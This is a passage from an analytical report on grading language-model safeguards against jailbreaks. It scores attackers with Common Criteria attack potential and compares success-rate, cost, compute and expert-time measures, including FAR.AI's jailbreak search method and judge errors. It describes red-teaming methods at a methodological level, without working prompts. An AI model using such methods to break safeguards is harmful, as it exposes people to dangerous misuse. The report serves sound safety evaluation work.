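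A product can pass with known flaws if exploiting them requires a stronger attacker than the requirement assumes. FMV, which runs Sweden's certification scheme, asks evaluators to report only the remaining flaws that require an attacker one level stronger, because evaluators will rarely have noticed flaws that require a much stronger one.

For example, a lone expert with public information, standard equipment and unlimited access scores 6 points for expertise, and only time can add more. To meet AVA_VAN.1 or AVA_VAN.2, a product must resist this attacker for more than two weeks. AVA_VAN.3 requires more than two months, AVA_VAN.4 more than four and AVA_VAN.5 more than six. EAL4, the level at which Microsoft certified Windows 2000, now includes AVA_VAN.3, according to the Common Criteria Maintenance Board's *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025).

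### Scoring a seven-hour jailbreak

Suppose a developer claims its model will not write working exploits, and somebody takes seven hours to find a jailbreak that makes it write them, close to a time the UK's AI Security Institute has reported for one model. An evaluator could describe the attack as the work of one expert with only public knowledge or, if several people took part and the developer had briefed them on its classifiers, as the work of multiple experts with restricted knowledge.

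| Factor | One expert, public knowledge | Several experts, restricted knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time: seven hours | 0 | 0 |
| Expertise | 6 | 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | 0 | 3 |
| Window of opportunity: easy | 1 | 1 |
| Equipment: standard | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 7 | 12 |
| Band | Basic | Enhanced-Basic |
| Requirements met | None | AVA_VAN.1 and 2 |

Both columns have the same model, jailbreak and time, but the safeguards fail every requirement under one description of the attacker and meet two under the other.

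The 12 points are open to dispute, and the same seven hours can fall into any of three bands. Several jailbreak specialists work in the same field, so the rule on multiple experts should reduce their score from 8 to 6 and the total to 10, which is still just within Enhanced-Basic. If the evaluator also decides that anybody with an account has unlimited access, the total drops to 9 and the band to Basic. However, the Common Criteria Maintenance Board counts developing more extensive attack scripts as specialised equipment. If the team wrote such scripts, the original 12 points become 16, the band is Moderate, and the safeguards meet AVA_VAN.3.

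Even the Board's worked example is scored incorrectly. In it, somebody at an unguarded terminal guesses a numeric password, which takes about 42 hours on average. The Board describes the access as "easy", which is worth 1 point, and a time of between a day and a week is worth another. These should total 2, but the Board gives a total of 1. Access for more than a day also counts as moderate under the Board's own definition, rather than easy. The mistake is harmless here because the total stays far below 10, but a similar one would have changed the jailbreak's band.

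Part of the trouble comes from scoring the people who found the attack instead of what the attack requires. A developer whose briefed testers succeed has an incentive to argue that they needed the briefing, because that adds 3 points. An evaluator could test that claim, though it would take another tester's time, by giving the same task to an expert who has had no briefing and does not know how the others did it. If that person also succeeds within a day, the restricted knowledge was unnecessary and should score 0.

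### Adapting the factors to language models

Elapsed time also applies to language models, but the units are too coarse. A jailbreak that takes ten minutes and one that takes seven hours both score 0, so a developer could make its safeguards take forty times as long to break without raising the score. A scale for safeguards would need to distinguish minutes, hours and days, and specify whether it counts elapsed hours or hours of labour, since ten people can do seventy hours of work in a working day.

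Expertise in the harmful field has to be rated separately from expertise in manipulating language models, because a good jailbreaker may know nothing about chemistry, or the reverse. Anthropic's severity scale separates them, with each skill affecting a different axis. An attack that needs both could fairly score 8 as the work of multiple experts.

The attacker must also be able to judge whether an answer is correct. With software this is often easy, because the attacker can run the code. A novice who gets instructions for making a weapon may be unable to spot a wrong step, and trying the instructions out could be expensive or fatal. Testers often have a referee or a list of correct answers, so they know when they have succeeded. An attacker who has neither might give up on a jailbreak that works, or trust one that produces confident but wrong answers. The attacker specification should therefore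 include who checks the answers.

Knowledge of the target is the factor that applies best to language models. Levels could distinguish attackers who know only what the developer has published, those who know how the classifiers work, and those who can inspect the model itself. The highest scores for this factor would mean little if anyone can download the model, because any attacker could then inspect it.

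The "window of opportunity" factor was designed for attackers who need to get near a device, often without being seen. For some hardware, where testing may destroy the device, evaluators count how many copies the attacker needs. The nearest equivalents for a language model are the number of accounts the attacker loses to bans and the number of requests the attack takes. The rating for this factor can change which assurance level the safeguards meet. Suppose the lone expert with public knowledge spends two months on a jailbreak. If nobody is watching for misuse, access is unlimited and the total is 13, so the safeguards fail AVA_VAN.3. If monitoring makes that much access "difficult", the total is 23 and they meet AVA_VAN.4.

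That would be a fair reward for good monitoring only if banned accounts are hard to replace. A hundred accounts might cost very little if the developer asks only for an email address, whereas a hundred smart cards from a controlled supply are difficult to obtain. The points should depend on the money and effort needed to open a new account, which an evaluator can measure by trying to open some.

Equipment now includes rented computing power and other AI models. The 2022 methodology counts hundreds of linked PCs as specialised, although an attacker can rent comparable power by the hour. AI attackers are harder to classify because they can count as both equipment and expertise. If a program can do an expert's trial and error, evaluators have to decide whether the attack needed an expert or only a layman with a program. The Common Criteria Maintenance Board allows one factor to replace another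 and notes that freely distributed tools reduce the expertise an attack needs. By that logic, an attack worth 13 points because it required an expert and a bespoke program could fall to zero points once somebody puts the program online.

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, measured how far automation can replace an expert. They built jailbreaks by combining 67 techniques, most of them adapted from public sources, and counted one as universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one of five fields of misuse. A computer assembled 1,000 combinations at random, and experts guided the choice of another 500. On Grok 4.5, about 6% of the random combinations (63) were universal, compared with 77% of the guided ones (385). On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were about 2% (18) and 46% (231).

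Expertise helped, but an attacker without it could have reached a universal jailbreak on either model by trying more combinations. The experts also had the most success with the weaknesses that random search exposed. So for weakly protected models, an assurance level that limits the attacker's skill but not the number of requests provides little assurance. Neither method found a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, so this result provides little evidence about whether these two models would resist an expert who keeps trying.

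Standards bodies have started to adapt the points for another kind of AI, image recognition systems such as those that identify faces or road signs. *ISO/IEC NP 25959 Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, a proposal that the British standards body BSI put out for comment, argues that laboratories cannot apply the general table to such systems without changes or extra guidance. Its suggested measures include the number of queries, graphics processor time, and whether the attacker has black-box access (inputs and outputs only) or white-box access (the internals as well).

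The proposal is also meant to reduce the amount of published research that evaluators have to search for possible attacks. BSI counted about 2,750 papers from 2022 to 2024 with "adversarial attacks" in the title, against 57 for "buffer overflow", a classic software flaw. A better table would let a laboratory ignore papers whose attacks need a stronger attacker than the product has to resist. For a low-risk product, the laboratory could concentrate on black-box attacks. For a self-driving car, it would assume that the attacker knows everything, including the training data and the defences.

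According to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3's *WG3 Liaison Statement to CCUF Nurnberg March 2026* (2026), the standard was still a working draft in March. The same group has also begun a standard on extending Common Criteria to AI functions in general, ISO/IEC 26160. Measures such as queries and computing time would transfer easily to language models, but others, such as how well an attacker hides changes to an image, would not. The proposal does not cover accounts or how to judge answers.

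### Finding a jailbreak and copying one

Finding the seven-hour jailbreak scores 7 or 12 points. Once it is public, someone else can paste it into a chat window in a few minutes, without expertise, inside knowledge or special equipment, so copying it scores 0 points, or 1 if the evaluator counts the access.

A published attack on a language model is usually easier to repeat than one on a physical device. The model's customers all use much the same system, so a prompt that works from one account will usually work from another. A thief who has read how to extract a key from a smart card still has to get hold of a card, and may need a laboratory to repeat the extraction.

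Smart-card evaluators therefore score an attack twice, once for identification (working out the attack) and once for exploitation (repeating it on another card). The EU's certification scheme adopted a new version of their guidance in December 2025, according to a list from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA makes the same distinction in its guidance on other secure hardware, where exploitation means what the attack requires "once a script is published". Evaluators then add the two scores because a complete attack includes both phases.

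Adding the score for finding an attack to the score for repeating it makes less sense for a language model. One jailbreak might take 16 points of effort to find and none to copy, while another takes 8 to find and 8 more for each new user. Both total 16, but the first is more dangerous once published because anybody can use it, whereas the effort of repeating the second still stops most people. A certificate should report the two scores separately so that a buyer can see how much protection remains after an attack is published.

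The score for copying can go back up, because a developer can block a published prompt for all its customers at once, which a card manufacturer cannot do for cards already in people's wallets. Timm and colleagues rewrote the public jailbreaks they used because they expected developers to have blocked the exact wording. The underlying method often survives, so the next attacker has to do some rewriting, though this takes much less work than discovering the jailbreak did. The amount of work depends on whether the developer has fixed the weakness or only blocked the prompt. An evaluator could measure this by giving a patched jailbreak to people of modest skill and timing how long they take to get it working again.

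### Scales that start with the attacker

Evaluators rate attack potential from an attack that somebody has already found. With other scales, they describe the attacker first and then judge whether the system would resist. Starting with the attacker is more convenient for planning a test, because testers can tell from the description whom to hire and for how long.

IEC 62443, a family of standards for the control systems in factories and power stations, has four security levels of this kind:

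- Level 1 protects against casual or accidental violations.
- Level 2 protects against deliberate attacks by people with simple means, few resources, general skills and low motivation.
- Level 3 assumes sophisticated means, moderate resources, moderate motivation and skills specific to control systems.
- Level 4 assumes the same specific skills with extensive resources and high motivation.

The ladder is easy to understand, but its adjectives are open to interpretation, and resources that one assessor calls "moderate" could be "extensive" to another. The standards compensate by listing the security features that each level requires, so an assessor mostly checks for those features and does not have to act as the attacker. This gives consistent results, but it relies on the committee having chosen features that would stop the attacker described. There is too little experience with language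 models to be confident in any such list.

IEC 62443 distinguishes between the security level a site's owner is aiming for, the level a product can support, and the level the installed system achieves. This distinction would be useful for safeguards too, because a company that buys access to a well-protected model and connects it to its own software might end up with weaker protection than the developer tested.

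*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, covers how to stop thieves from copying the files that make up a trained model. It describes attackers with numbers, whereas IEC 62443 uses adjectives. It defines five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and matches each with a security level that should stop most operations in that category.

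| Category | Who attacks | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | An amateur | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | One capable security professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, such as a major criminal group | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | A hundred people with varied skills, in a routine operation by a leading state agency | A year | Up to $10 million |
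| OC5 | A thousand people with abilities years ahead of public knowledge, in a top-priority state operation | Years | Up to $1 billion |

A developer can stage an OC2 attack by paying one professional for a few weeks, and two developers who do so will have run roughly comparable tests. Nobody could design comparable tests from the words "simple means" and "few resources". A test can also clearly show that an OC2 claim is false. If one expert finds the forbidden jailbreak in seven hours, the safeguards do not withstand an attacker who has weeks.

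RAND's attacker categories would need changing before they could be used to grade safeguards, because stealing a model takes different abilities from misusing one. Much of what separates OC4 and OC5 from the rest, such as recruiting insiders, breaking into buildings and intercepting communications, is of little help to someone attacking a model through prompts. A state with those abilities might also prefer to steal the model or build its own.

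The bottom of the scale, on the other hand, is too coarse. A teenager who copies a public jailbreak, an amateur with an automated tool and a hobbyist with a week to spare would all be OC1, though safeguards that stop the first might not stop the others. A scale for jailbreaks would put most of its steps between the teenager and a professional team working for several months. Like RAND's scale, it could specify people, time and money, but it could also specify the number of accounts and requests, the inside knowledge, and the AI tools allowed. The tools would need a date, since "an amateur with an AI assistant" will be a stronger attacker next year.

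### The attacker missing from the Windows 2000 certificate

All these scales rank attackers by strength, but a certificate can also fail its readers by leaving out a weak attacker, as the Windows 2000 certificate did. In 2002, EAL4 required a product to resist people with low attack potential, but the profile behind the certificate assumed that users were not hostile. The profile also excluded an ordinary office connected to the internet, because it applied to a networked product only if the entire network was under the same constraints and in "a single management domain", a condition quoted in TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on Recent Microsoft Common Criteria News* (2005).

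Few people bought Windows to use it under the conditions of its EAL4 evaluation. In *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, Shapiro summarized those conditions as advice not to connect the computer to the internet, run email on it or install software from anyone the owner did not completely trust.

Shapiro also blamed the way the standards community described its levels. The profile was meant for places with a "moderate level of risk", and Shapiro (2002) called the word "moderate" very unfortunate in a mailing-list discussion, *Windows 2000 declared secure*. People who worked on Common Criteria feared that buyers would think assurance impossibly difficult, so they tended towards "grade inflation", making the levels sound somewhat more effective than they were and badly understating the importance of going higher. As a result, Shapiro argued, hardly anybody asked for higher levels, and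 the US National Security Agency saw no need to publish guidance on how to evaluate them.

Defenders of the certificate replied that its scope was explicit. Jarvis (2004), in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, complained that somebody linked to Shapiro's essay every time Common Criteria was in the news. He thought Shapiro had the general idea right, but that people often overstate what an EAL implies about a product's security. Course notes in METU OpenCourseWare's *Data Protection and Security* suggest writing the rating as "CAPP/EAL4", with the initials of the Controlled Access Protection Profile in front, so that the number always appears with its assumptions.

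The reply is correct about the certificate, but it does not help much with how people used it. Microsoft promoted the certification heavily, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003). Other vendors also treated the number as a ranking. A comment on the TaoSecurity post quotes the security company Secure Computing advertising its EAL4+ certificate as "far stronger than other vendors' EAL4 ratings". Nobody could tell whether that was true without knowing what each product had to withstand.

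The Blaster worm also shows that the attacker's strength was not the problem. Skilled Polish researchers discovered the flaw that the worm used. Within weeks of their announcement, an 18-year-old was spreading a modified copy. That attack would score close to 0 points, so EAL4 should have covered it, but the profile excluded hostile outsiders regardless of how their attacks scored.

A level for safeguards has to state who the attacker is, how they get access, and how strong they are. A certificate for Mythos 5, which is available only to a few selected partners, might reasonably assume that users are honest and that the main danger is a stolen account. The same assumption would have made a certificate for Fable 5 worthless, because that model was public. If both models were certified at "level 3" without stating the assumption, a buyer could not tell from the level that only one had been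 tested against malicious users.

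## Measuring robustness as probability, time or cost

An assurance level needs a numerical threshold that a product can pass or fail. For safeguards, the threshold could apply to the share of attacks that succeed, the time an expert takes to find a jailbreak, or the money or computing power an attack requires. Researchers have published figures of all these kinds, but the figures are hard to compare, and a developer can improve some of them without making its safeguards stronger.

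### Attack success rate and the worst case

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which an attack obtains the forbidden behaviour. It depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. In November 2026 the testing company Gray Swan held a public contest in which 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 2.8% of the messages broke a model's safeguards, but 1,179 of the people, or 26%, succeeded at least once. The success rate per person was therefore about nine times the rate per message.

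Attackers can also try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For requests about chemical weapons, Gray Swan puts the chance that a single attempt succeeds at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon, both released since the summer. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of breaking the first model within about 50 attempts and the second within about 12.

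Real attempts are not independent. An average success rate of 1.4% could mean that every request gets through 1.4% of the time, or that 1.4% of requests always get through and the rest never do. Repeating a request helps the attacker only in the first case. *The Great Pretender* (2026) describes a method, developed by Feng and colleagues, that estimates how success rates vary across requests and can predict the success rate over 1,000 attempts from about 100. A level based on success rates would at least have to state how many attempts the attacker gets, because "below 1% after 100 attempts" is a much harder standard than "below 1% per attempt".

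The success rate also varies with the instructions a company gives the model before the user's first message. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) therefore treats the rate as a function of the model, the attack and the model's operating state. Most earlier studies tested only one state.

A more basic problem is that attackers do not choose their attacks at random. They use the best one they have. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, defines robustness by the worst case:

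Robustness(f) = 1 − sup Risk(a, f), over all attacks a in the set A

Here f is the model, and "sup" means, roughly, the maximum. A is the set of admissible attacks, which depends on the attacker's assumed knowledge, number of queries, time and computing power. Risk is the expected damage, scaled from 0 to 1. If every success counts as 1 and every failure as 0, the risk of an attack is its success rate. Suppose 999 attacks never work and one works 90% of the time. The average success rate is 0.09%, but the worst-case robustness is only 0.1.

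Nobody can measure the worst case directly, because A contains practically anything a person could type. Testers can try only some of these attacks, so the best one they find gives a lower bound on the greatest risk. More testing can raise that bound, but it can never prove that no better attack exists. Maloyan therefore treats the success rate as an estimate of vulnerability to a fixed family of attacks, and any published rate needs to be accompanied by a statement of that family.

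### The price of a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, launched in July 2026, uses a sample of attacks to express robustness as a price. The sample consists of the 1,500 combinations of known techniques described earlier. One experienced tester guided the choice of the 500 non-random combinations, so another tester's 500 might have done better or worse.

FAR.AI wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half of them ask for specific technical information that has little legitimate use. The other half state a harmful purpose openly. Running every combination on every request would have taken 540,000 attempts per model, so FAR.AI narrowed the candidates down in three stages:

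1. Every combination faces eight requests in each field. It advances in a field if it works on at least four of them.
2. The survivors face 24 new requests in that field and must work on at least half.
3. The remaining combinations face all 72 requests and must work on at least 75% to count as universal for that model and field.

The first stage takes only 60,000 attempts per model and loses few good candidates. A combination that works on exactly 75% of requests has about a 3% chance of failing this stage.

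*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak at $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimated that finding one by this method, if one exists, would probably cost more than $14,000. These figures assume a low-effort attacker, and expert guidance made universal jailbreaks much easier to find on both Grok and Gemini.

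FAR.AI calculates the price of a jailbreak in two ways. The simpler method divides the money spent on a model and field by the number of universal jailbreaks found, and the headline figures seem to come from it. The other estimates what an attacker would pay to find one jailbreak and confirm that it is reliable, and its results look rather different.

| Field | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
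|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | None found |
| Biological | None found | None found | None found |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | None found |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | None found |
| Cyberattacks | $206 | $581 | None found |

The two sets of figures differ even on which field is weakest. In the announcement, cyberattacks are the cheapest field to break on Grok, at $24. In the table, they are the most expensive of the four fields where the safeguards broke. If a level required a price of at least $100, Grok's cyber safeguards would fail on one figure and pass on the other, so a standard would have to specify the formula for the price as well as the threshold. The announcement also says the $58 attack drew harmful information from every field, but in the detailed results neither Grok nor Gemini had a universal jailbreak for biology.

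FAR.AI grades a model's safeguards as weak if breaking them costs less than $500, moderate if it costs $500 to $5,000, and strong if it costs more. These bands are the closest anyone has come to attaching levels to a measurement of safeguards, but the thresholds are low. The RAND Corporation's second-weakest attacker, a lone professional with up to $10,000, could afford to break a model at the bottom of the "strong" band.

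The Minimal Standard for Safeguards, published with the leaderboard, lists attacks that a leading model should withstand because other developers' working defences already stop them. FAR.AI regards failure as proof that a model's safeguards are behind current practice, but doesn't regard a pass as proof that they are secure. The standard covers only static attacks, which do not change in response to the model. An adaptive attack needs its own search against the live model, which FAR.AI judged too expensive to repeat across so many models. It expects adaptive attacks to be most useful against the best-protected models, in which it found no weaknesses.

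### What finding nothing shows

Failures still carry some information, and a short calculation shows how much. Suppose that a share p of all possible candidates are universal jailbreaks, and that a tester draws n candidates at random. The chance that all n fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

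The last line holds because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. For 1,500 failures, the bound is 3/1,500, or 0.2%. If more than one candidate in 500 worked, the tester would have had a more than 95% chance of finding at least one.

An attacker who draws from the same pool needs 1/p candidates on average, here at least 500. Multiplying this number by the cost of testing one candidate gives a lower bound on the average cost of an attack. FAR.AI published a lower bound of $14,200, or about $28 per candidate.

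FAR.AI's own formula has the same core:

Cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (N / W) × R

The average price of one attempt is c. The attacker tests each candidate with eight attempts, and the share s that passes is tested further, up to a total of 103 attempts each, which is enough to distinguish a success rate of 85% from one of 75% fairly reliably. N is the number of candidates and W is the number expected to pass both tests, so the attacker has to work through N/W candidates to find one that passes. R raises the price if the successful candidates are near-copies of each other, because ten versions of one idea are harder to find by chance than ten separate ideas. If no candidate works, W is zero and the price is infinite. FAR.AI then sets W to 3, the same 3 as in 3/n, and N/W again comes to 500.

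The published floor of $14,200 nevertheless looks too high for an attacker who screens candidates, because it is the same as for one who runs all 103 attempts on every candidate. On a well-protected model, almost every candidate should fail the screen, so the attacker would pay for only eight attempts on most of them. By the formula, that would lower the floor to about $1,100. The floor is also the same for all four models, although the price of an attempt should differ between them.

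Even a correct floor would be an average, so some attackers would spend less, although FAR.AI presents it as the least that an attacker would have to spend. If one candidate in 500 works, about 18% of attackers will find a working one among their first 100, for at most a fifth of the average price.

The calculation also assumes that the 1,500 failures are independent. One person picked 500 of the candidates, and all of them reuse the same few dozen techniques, so a defence that stops one technique stops many candidates. If the set were equivalent to only 300 independent draws, the bound would rise to 1% and the floor would fall to a fifth of its value.

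The bound does not hold for an attacker who learns from each attempt. For example, suppose a tester tries 1,500 random combinations on a padlock with four dials and 10,000 possible combinations. None of them work, and the tester correctly concludes that random guessing would take at least 500 tries on average. A thief who discovers that each dial clicks at the right digit can open the same lock in at most 40 tries. A model's responses can give an attacker similar hints, such as which version of a request came closest to working.

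This has already happened to published defences. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Nasr and colleagues, who attacked 12 defences with reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time. FAR.AI's floor therefore applies only to an attacker who buys a toolkit and runs it without adapting it.

### Errors in grading

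When there are hundreds of thousands of answers to check, another language model, known as a judge, usually decides whether each one is harmful. FAR.AI had GPT-5.4-mini score each answer on whether it complied, whether it stayed on the subject and how many items it contained from a prepared list of harmful details. An answer had to pass all three tests to count as harmful.

To check the judge, FAR.AI's staff graded 600 answers by hand. The judge wrongly reported a success in 2.3% of the answers that people considered harmless, and missed 23.6% of the true successes. The miss rate had been 28.5% before reviewers rechecked the cases where the judge and the staff disagreed. They did not recheck the cases where the two agreed, so the review could only improve the judge's measured accuracy.

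The judge's misses matter more than their average rate suggests, because a jailbreak has to score 75% to count as universal. If the judge misses 23.6% of successes at random, a jailbreak that works on 90% of requests will score about 69% and won't count. In biology the judge missed 20 of 60 true successes, so by the same reasoning even a perfect jailbreak would score only about 67%. This may partly explain why FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for biology on the two weak models.

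However, the misses cannot have been entirely random. The judge also missed 27% of successes for explosives. Random misses at that rate would have kept measured success below 75% there too, yet FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for explosives on both models. Most misses were probably borderline answers, which a strong jailbreak produces less often. The biology result also has a simpler explanation. In Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's Gleave says that developers started with biology and that harmful requests are easier to define there than in chemistry.

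The judge's miss rate for the strongest models is unknown. The hand-graded sample included no answers from Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. It included 200 from the older Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but the graders found no true successes among them, so the sample cannot show how often the judge misses them.

Other judges do worse. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) collected 6,642 answers that one automated judge had marked as harmful. Human graders considered only 1,437 of them harmful. Schwinn and colleagues then tested four other judges on a balanced selection of these answers, and on average the judges did only slightly better than chance. Combining their verdicts did not help, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes.

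The comparison to a coin toss is harsh because the sample left out plain refusals, which any judge can recognise. But disputed answers decide close results. Each attempt in an attack gives the judge another chance to mistake a failure for a success, and most studies stop at the first apparent success, even when an attack makes thousands of attempts. On one small model, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest once Schwinn and colleagues corrected for these errors. They recommend collecting several apparent successes for each request before counting the attack on it as successful.

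Judges also err in opposite directions. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares four of them on 596 answers graded by people. A classifier trained for the task caught 97% of the harmful answers but raised more false alarms. Three general chat models raised few false alarms but caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful answers. A developer that switched from the chat model that caught 65% to the one that caught 6% could cut its reported attack success rate to about a tenth without changing the model being tested.

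None of this grading shows that the harmful answers are correct. FAR.AI did not check their accuracy, and human graders in the study by Schwinn and colleagues marked an answer as harmful even if its instructions would not have worked. Earlier research found that jailbroken models sometimes become much less accurate, which would make a successful attack less dangerous than it looked. Cognitive Revolution reports newer work by Anthropic that found almost no such loss in the latest models, so assurance levels should not depend on jailbreaks reducing accuracy.

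### Computing power

Ehghaghi and colleagues measure effort in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. In their example, one model complies with a harmful request immediately, and another refuses nine times and complies on the tenth. If the test allows ten attempts, the attack success rate is 100% for both models, although the second took ten times as much work.

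The paper shows the difference with a risk-compute curve, which plots the share of harmful requests that have succeeded so far against the average computation used on each request. The amount of computation at which the curve reaches 50% is a single figure that an assurance level could use.

Ehghaghi and colleagues tested ten small models with three kinds of attack, allowing at most ten queries per request. Against the 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, the attack that needed the least computation reached a 50% success rate after about 23 trillion operations, while the one that needed the most took 400 trillion. The attack that needed the least also ended with a higher success rate, 94% compared with 73%. A developer that tested only the attack that needed the most computation could have presented the model as 17 times harder to break than it was.

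Model size distorts comparisons of robustness based on computation. The compute-intensive attack needed 20 times as much computation against the 7-billion-parameter model as against the half-billion-parameter one. But each query to the larger model takes about 14 times as much computation, because computation per query is proportional to the number of parameters. Most of the apparent gain in robustness would therefore have appeared even if the larger model had failed after the same number of steps.

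If an attack never reaches 50%, Ehghaghi and colleagues record the computation as infinite. Like FAR.AI's empty cells, an infinite value means only that the test ended before the attack succeeded.

### Expert time

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, has measured robustness by the time its own experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, compares two models released six months apart. The team needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the first and more than seven hours for the second. It had broken every model it had tried.

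Part of that rise reflects what attackers already knew. The team broke the first model with a public attack, so the 10 minutes are closer to the time needed to copy a jailbreak than to find one. Times also vary within the same model. One model took about five hours to break for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests, because its developer had concentrated its defences on biology. Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric" and says the institute is working on better ones.

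Newer estimates are higher for the best-protected models. In mid-2026 Cognitive Revolution reported Gleave's view that a determined expert would need weeks to break OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. FAR.AI had never needed more than a few hours to break a model whose files anyone can download. These are one expert's impressions, from a different team, so they do not extend the institute's series, but a rise from hours to weeks fits its trend.

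Measuring robustness in expert time has the advantage of allowing for learning, since an expert with 40 hours can study the model's replies and change course as often as necessary. The calculation for zero successes works again if each trial is one person rather than one attempt. If 20 experts each spend 40 hours and none succeeds, the bound is about 14%, so up to one in seven experts of the same kind might still succeed within 40 hours. Lowering the bound to 1% would take about 300 experts and 12,000 hours.

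This also shows why a total number of hours is so uninformative. Anthropic's 1,000 hours of bug-bounty testing for Fable 5 could have been 25 people working for 40 hours each, which would put an upper bound of about 11% on the success rate of skilled attackers who spend a week trying. It could also have been 1,000 people who gave up after an hour, which would be strong evidence about casual users but almost none about more persistent attackers.

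### Which numbers are easiest to game, and which go out of date

The success rate is the easiest measure to manipulate. A developer can lower it by testing weak attacks, allowing only one attempt per request or picking a judge that misses most successes, and still report its results truthfully. Having an outside tester use secret requests removes much of the temptation. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark requests private for a related reason, to keep them out of training data. But the rate can still change after publication. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports on a set of 542 biology prompts that the biosecurity group runs repeatedly on the same models. Most scores barely changed over a month, but in early November the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%.

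A price in dollars is easy to understand but also easy to inflate. FAR.AI's formula starts with what the developer charges for an attempt, so a company that doubled its prices would double its cost-to-jailbreak without changing its safeguards, and price cuts would lower it. A standard could avoid this by using a fixed reference price for every model, but the result would no longer describe what an attacker would really pay. FAR.AI also responsibly gave developers its unredacted findings before publication so that they could fix the weaknesses. However, a developer that blocks those particular combinations will get a higher cost-to-jailbreak in the next test, whether or not it has fixed the underlying problem.

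The amount of computation an attack needs does not depend on prices or on the speed of current chips, so it is easier to compare across years than a dollar figure. It still falls whenever somebody invents a more efficient attack. The larger problem is that outsiders cannot calculate it for a model like Fable 5 without knowing the model's size, so they would have to rely on the developer's word.

The time experts need to break a model is the hardest measure to fake if an independent body chooses the experts, and the easiest if the developer does, since slow testers make any model look strong. A result goes out of date as experts get better tools, and a newly published jailbreak can invalidate it immediately. The test is also too expensive to repeat for every release.

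A workable level would probably use more than one of these numbers. An automated test like FAR.AI's is cheap enough to run on every new version, and finding a universal jailbreak for $58 is sufficient reason to fail a model. Only models that pass need weeks of expert testing, and the experts' result should determine how high those models are graded.

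## Specifying how deep the testing went

A result such as "no universal jailbreak found" means little unless the reader knows how hard the testers looked. An assurance level therefore has to set a minimum depth of testing, meaning the effort, access and range a test needs before its result counts. Security testers have faced this problem for decades with ordinary computer systems, and their standards solve parts of it.

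### The parameters of depth

An assurance level needs to specify both the hours of expert work and the number of queries. If it specified only the hours, a developer could slow the testers down with strict limits on their accounts. A tester could meet a requirement based only on queries by leaving a program running overnight and never reading the replies. People can also send more messages than expected. Participants in Gray Swan's November 2026 contest sent an average of about 1,260 each in 12 days, although a few enthusiasts may account for much of the total.

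Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish three levels of access to a model. Testers may see its internals, its outputs with the numerical scores behind them, or only its text. The researchers also measured the effect of knowing how a defence works. Their attack on one called MELON succeeded 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% of the time with full knowledge of its design and code.

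Testers can reasonably have more access than the attacker described in the claim, because they have only weeks to find weaknesses, while attackers have as long as the model stays on sale. Inside knowledge makes up for some of the missing time. Testers should repeat any successful attack through an ordinary account, because a weakness that only an insider can reach does not refute a claim about outsiders.

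Coverage is the range of harms and interfaces in the test. Suppose a team has 400 hours to test a model for 12 kinds of harm, in five languages, through a website, a programming interface and a coding tool. That is a little over two hours for each of the 180 combinations. The team will sensibly concentrate on a few of them, but if it spends 390 hours on biology, the 400-hour total is almost useless to a bank worried about cyberattacks. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the same model can take far longer to break for biology than for other harms, so hours spent on one harm are little evidence of how well the model resists the rest. A level should set a minimum amount of testing for each harm it covers.

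Skill is harder to specify, because jailbreaking is too young a field for long careers or respected qualifications. A better measure would be a trial before the real test, in which the team attacks a model with known weaknesses and shows that it can find them. Automated attacks need the same check. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that such attacks often fail even against language models with no defences. If a program breaks only 60% of undefended models, its failure against a defended one is weak evidence that the defence works.

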